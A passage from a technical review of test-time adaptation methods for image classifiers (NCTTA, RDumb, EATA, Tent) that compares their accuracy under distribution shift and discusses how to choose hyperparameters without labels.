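Chen, Du and colleagues (2025), in *Neural Collapse in Test-Time Adaptation*, start from the geometry of a well-trained network. "Neural collapse" is an established term for something desirable and has nothing to do with a model predicting one class for everything. Late in training, the features of each class gather tightly around their average, and this average points in the same direction as the classifier's weights for that class. Chen, Du and colleagues extend this to individual images, measuring the distance between an image's features h and the weights w_j of class j after scaling both to length 1:

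d_j = ‖h/‖h‖ − w_j/‖w_j‖‖

The distance between an image's features and a class's weights is zero if they point in the same direction and 1.41 if they are at right angles. During training, the distance to the correct class's weights shrank toward zero. On corrupted images that the model misclassified, the features were far from the correct class's weights and closer to those of a wrong class. The gap between these two distances widened as the corruption became more severe.

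This account of why accuracy falls is partly circular. If all weight vectors have the same length and the classifier has no other terms, the predicted class is by definition the one with the smallest d_j. A misclassified image must then be closer to the wrong class. How far the features move is informative, because an image just across a boundary is easier to recover than one deep inside another class's region.

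The remedy, NCTTA, converts the distances into scores, averages them with the predicted probabilities, and selects the k classes with the highest combined scores instead of relying on a single pseudo-label. An added loss pulls the features toward the weights of these classes and away from the others. If the right class ranks second and k is at least 2, the update no longer pushes the features away from it. NCTTA also keeps an entropy loss and an entropy filter, and still gives extra weight to images whose predictions are confident and whose features are close to the predicted class.

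With a vision transformer on ImageNet-C at severity 5, NCTTA reached 66.5% accuracy, compared with 51.9% for Tent, 63.9% for EATA and 63.5% for DeYO. Nearly half of NCTTA's lead over Tent came from snow and frost, where Tent fell below 20%. The parts of NCTTA work much better together. In the ablation, adding only the alignment loss to Tent raised accuracy from 51.1% to 54.8%, but removing it from the full method lowered accuracy from 66.5% to 53.2%.

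The Waterbirds results include the comparison missing from the DeYO experiments, a model with only its normalization statistics re-estimated:

| Method | Average accuracy | Worst-group accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| No adaptation | 92.1% | 70.9% |
| New statistics only | 91.2% | 61.8% |
| Tent | 91.7% | 63.5% |
| EATA | 91.5% | 63.1% |
| DeYO | 92.9% | 75.7% |
| NCTTA | 93.1% | 76.6% |

Using new statistics alone lowered worst-group accuracy by nine points, and Tent's entropy steps recovered almost two of them, so the statistics caused all of the loss in this run. Tent's failure on Waterbirds is therefore weaker evidence against entropy minimization than it first appears, although the effects of the statistics and the entropy steps may differ in the DeYO experiments, which used a less accurate model.

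NCTTA's gain on the worst group is also hard to attribute to the alignment loss, because the paper's ablation covers only corrupted images. When a model trained on the photographs in PACS classified sketches, NCTTA reached 46.2%, below Tent's 48.8%. If the features have moved so far that the right class is not among the top k, the loss still pulls them toward wrong classes.

### Restoring the source model on a schedule

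A model adapted with any of these losses can still accumulate errors over a long stream. RDumb, which Press and colleagues proposed in the paper of the same name, limits this by resetting all adapted parameters to their source-model values every 1,000 steps, regardless of the model's state. With 64 images per batch, a reset happens every 64,000 images. Between resets, RDumb adapts with EATA's two filters and sample weights but without its Fisher penalty.

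Of the seven earlier gradient-based methods in the comparison, only EATA stayed above the unadapted ResNet-50 on all three levels of the CCC benchmark. RDumb was more accurate than EATA on each:

| Stream | No adaptation | EATA | RDumb |
|---|---|---|---|
| 15 corruptions in sequence | 18.0% | 41.8% | 46.5% |
| CCC-Easy | 34.1% | 48.2% | 49.3% |
| CCC-Medium | 17.3% | 35.4% | 38.9% |
| CCC-Hard | 1.5% | 8.7% | 9.6% |

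On CCC-Medium, the same filters without resets had ended at 1.1%, so the resets made the difference between collapse and the best result.

Resets work well here because the model adapts quickly and its accuracy later declines slowly. On the corruptions that Press and colleagues set aside for tuning, accuracy peaked after about 12,500 images, or 200 steps, and then fell more slowly than it had risen. A reset therefore lowers accuracy briefly but removes all the accumulated damage. A penalty such as EATA's acts on every step, including the useful early ones, and it slowed adaptation in Press and colleagues' tests.

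The exact reset interval matters little within a broad range. On the tuning corruptions, accuracy was 42.1% with a reset every 125 steps, 46.0% at 500, 46.7% at 1,000 and 46.4% at 2,000. RDumb was also less sensitive than EATA to a poor entropy threshold. When the threshold was raised from 0.4 to 0.7 times ln 1,000, EATA's accuracy fell almost to chance on all CCC levels, but RDumb's did not.

Scheduled resets can't help much if the model collapses soon after each one. Under severe Gaussian noise, Tent began to collapse on a group-normalized ResNet-50 after about 120 batches. With resets every 1,000 steps, it would spend most of each interval collapsed. Resets also don't fix a loss that favors wrong answers from the start. On CCC-Hard, RDumb lowered a Swin transformer's accuracy from 9.3% to 8.0%, and EATA was more accurate than RDumb on four of the nine networks tested.

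*Rethinking the Teacher-Student Framework for Test-Time Adaptation* (2026) objects that RDumb's accuracy drops sharply after each reset, that the best reset interval probably differs between streams, and that Press and colleagues tested only corruptions. It reports that its own method reaches comparable accuracy without tuning. The drops matter wherever a user needs steady performance, and an average over millions of images hides them. The objection about the interval is weaker for corruptions, because accuracy changed little between intervals of 500 and 2,000 steps, but those results don't cover new styles or backgrounds.

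Resetting only when the model shows signs of trouble would avoid needless drops in accuracy, but it requires a more reliable warning than SAR's entropy threshold or a skew in the predictions. The size of the network's weights is no more reliable. Press and colleagues found that the weights keep growing during long runs of entropy minimization, but grow rapidly only after accuracy has collapsed.

### Why entropy can't choose the settings

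Published results usually come from settings researchers chose with some knowledge of the labels. *On Pitfalls of Test-Time Adaptation* (2023) benchmarked ten adaptation methods and found them very sensitive to settings such as the learning rate. Even choosing settings with the current batch's true labels could harm later batches, because each update carries over.

*On Pitfalls of Test-Time Adaptation* found that the benefit of adaptation also varies greatly with the quality and properties of the source model. It found that training with data augmentation, which can make a model more robust before adaptation, does not reliably make it adapt better. Even with well-chosen settings, no method in the benchmark handled every type of shift, including spurious features and changes in class frequencies. A learning rate that suits one network and corruption is therefore a weak guide to what will suit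 another network or corruption.

Entropy looks like a natural criterion for choosing between settings, since it needs no labels and is already part of the loss. Cygert, Sójka and colleagues (2024), in *Realistic Evaluation of Test-Time Adaptation Algorithms*, tested it against several alternatives. They ran each method with different learning rates, momentum values and, for EATA and SAR, method-specific settings, then let each criterion choose a configuration. On CIFAR-100-C, where the unadapted model was 53.6% accurate, the chosen configurations reached:

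| Criterion | Tent | EATA | SAR |
|---|---|---|---|
| True labels of all test images | 60.2% | 62.4% | 60.0% |
| True labels of 100 test images | 59.2% | 62.0% | 59.3% |
| Accuracy on the source data after adaptation | 59.9% | 61.8% | 59.5% |
| Accuracy on another labeled test set | 59.6% | 61.9% | 45.7% |
| Consistency between altered copies of an image | 59.6% | 58.6% | 48.8% |
| Density of similar predictions in feature space | 40.8% | 39.4% | 58.3% |
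| Lowest entropy | 5.3% | 21.0% | 11.7% |

Choosing settings by entropy worked very badly for all three methods because a collapsed model has entropy near zero. If any setting causes collapse, choosing the lowest entropy is likely to select it over a working model, which should stay uncertain about images that are hard to recognize. In 22 of 30 combinations of method and dataset, the configuration with the lowest entropy was no more accurate than the one with median accuracy.

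Entropy was a much better criterion for methods that do not simply minimize it on each prediction. For AdaContrast, which trains a network to give similar outputs for altered copies of an image, selecting settings by entropy gave 63.7% accuracy, close to the best possible 64.4%, while selecting them by consistency gave 38.0%. Cygert and colleagues therefore suggest judging a method by a quantity it does not optimize: consistency for Tent, EATA and SAR, and density in feature space for methods that train for consistency. This usually gave accuracy within a few points of the best settings. On longer or harder streams it could select degenerate models, unsurprisingly, since a model that gives every image the same label is also perfectly consistent.

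The ranking of methods also depends on the criterion used to choose their settings. When settings were chosen with true labels, EATA ranked second and Tent sixth in the study's overall comparison, but Tent beat EATA under four of the five criteria that used no test labels. Small differences between methods in published tables may therefore reflect tuning that a user without labels could not repeat.

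One way to reduce the problem is to use a method that depends less on its settings. Of the methods Cygert and colleagues tested, only MEMO, which adapts to altered copies of a single image and then resets, was robust to the choice of settings. Its accuracy on CIFAR-100-C stayed between 59.3% and 61.3% whichever criterion was used to choose them. But MEMO takes a lot of computation, and Tan and colleagues needed 64 backward passes per image to run it. ZeroSiam is a candidate that needs less computation. On a vision transformer, changing its predictor's learning rate tenfold moved accuracy by about one point. Chen, Niu and colleagues also propose a way to set that rate without any data, but the encoder's separate learning rate still has to be chosen.

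Estimators such as AETTA could also be used to compare settings while the model adapts, as long as they detect collapse. If labels can be obtained, a few may be more useful than a better label-free criterion. At 60% accuracy, an estimate from 100 labeled images has a standard error of about 5 points. That is too imprecise to choose between two good learning rates, but it easily distinguishes a working model from one whose accuracy has collapsed to 5%.
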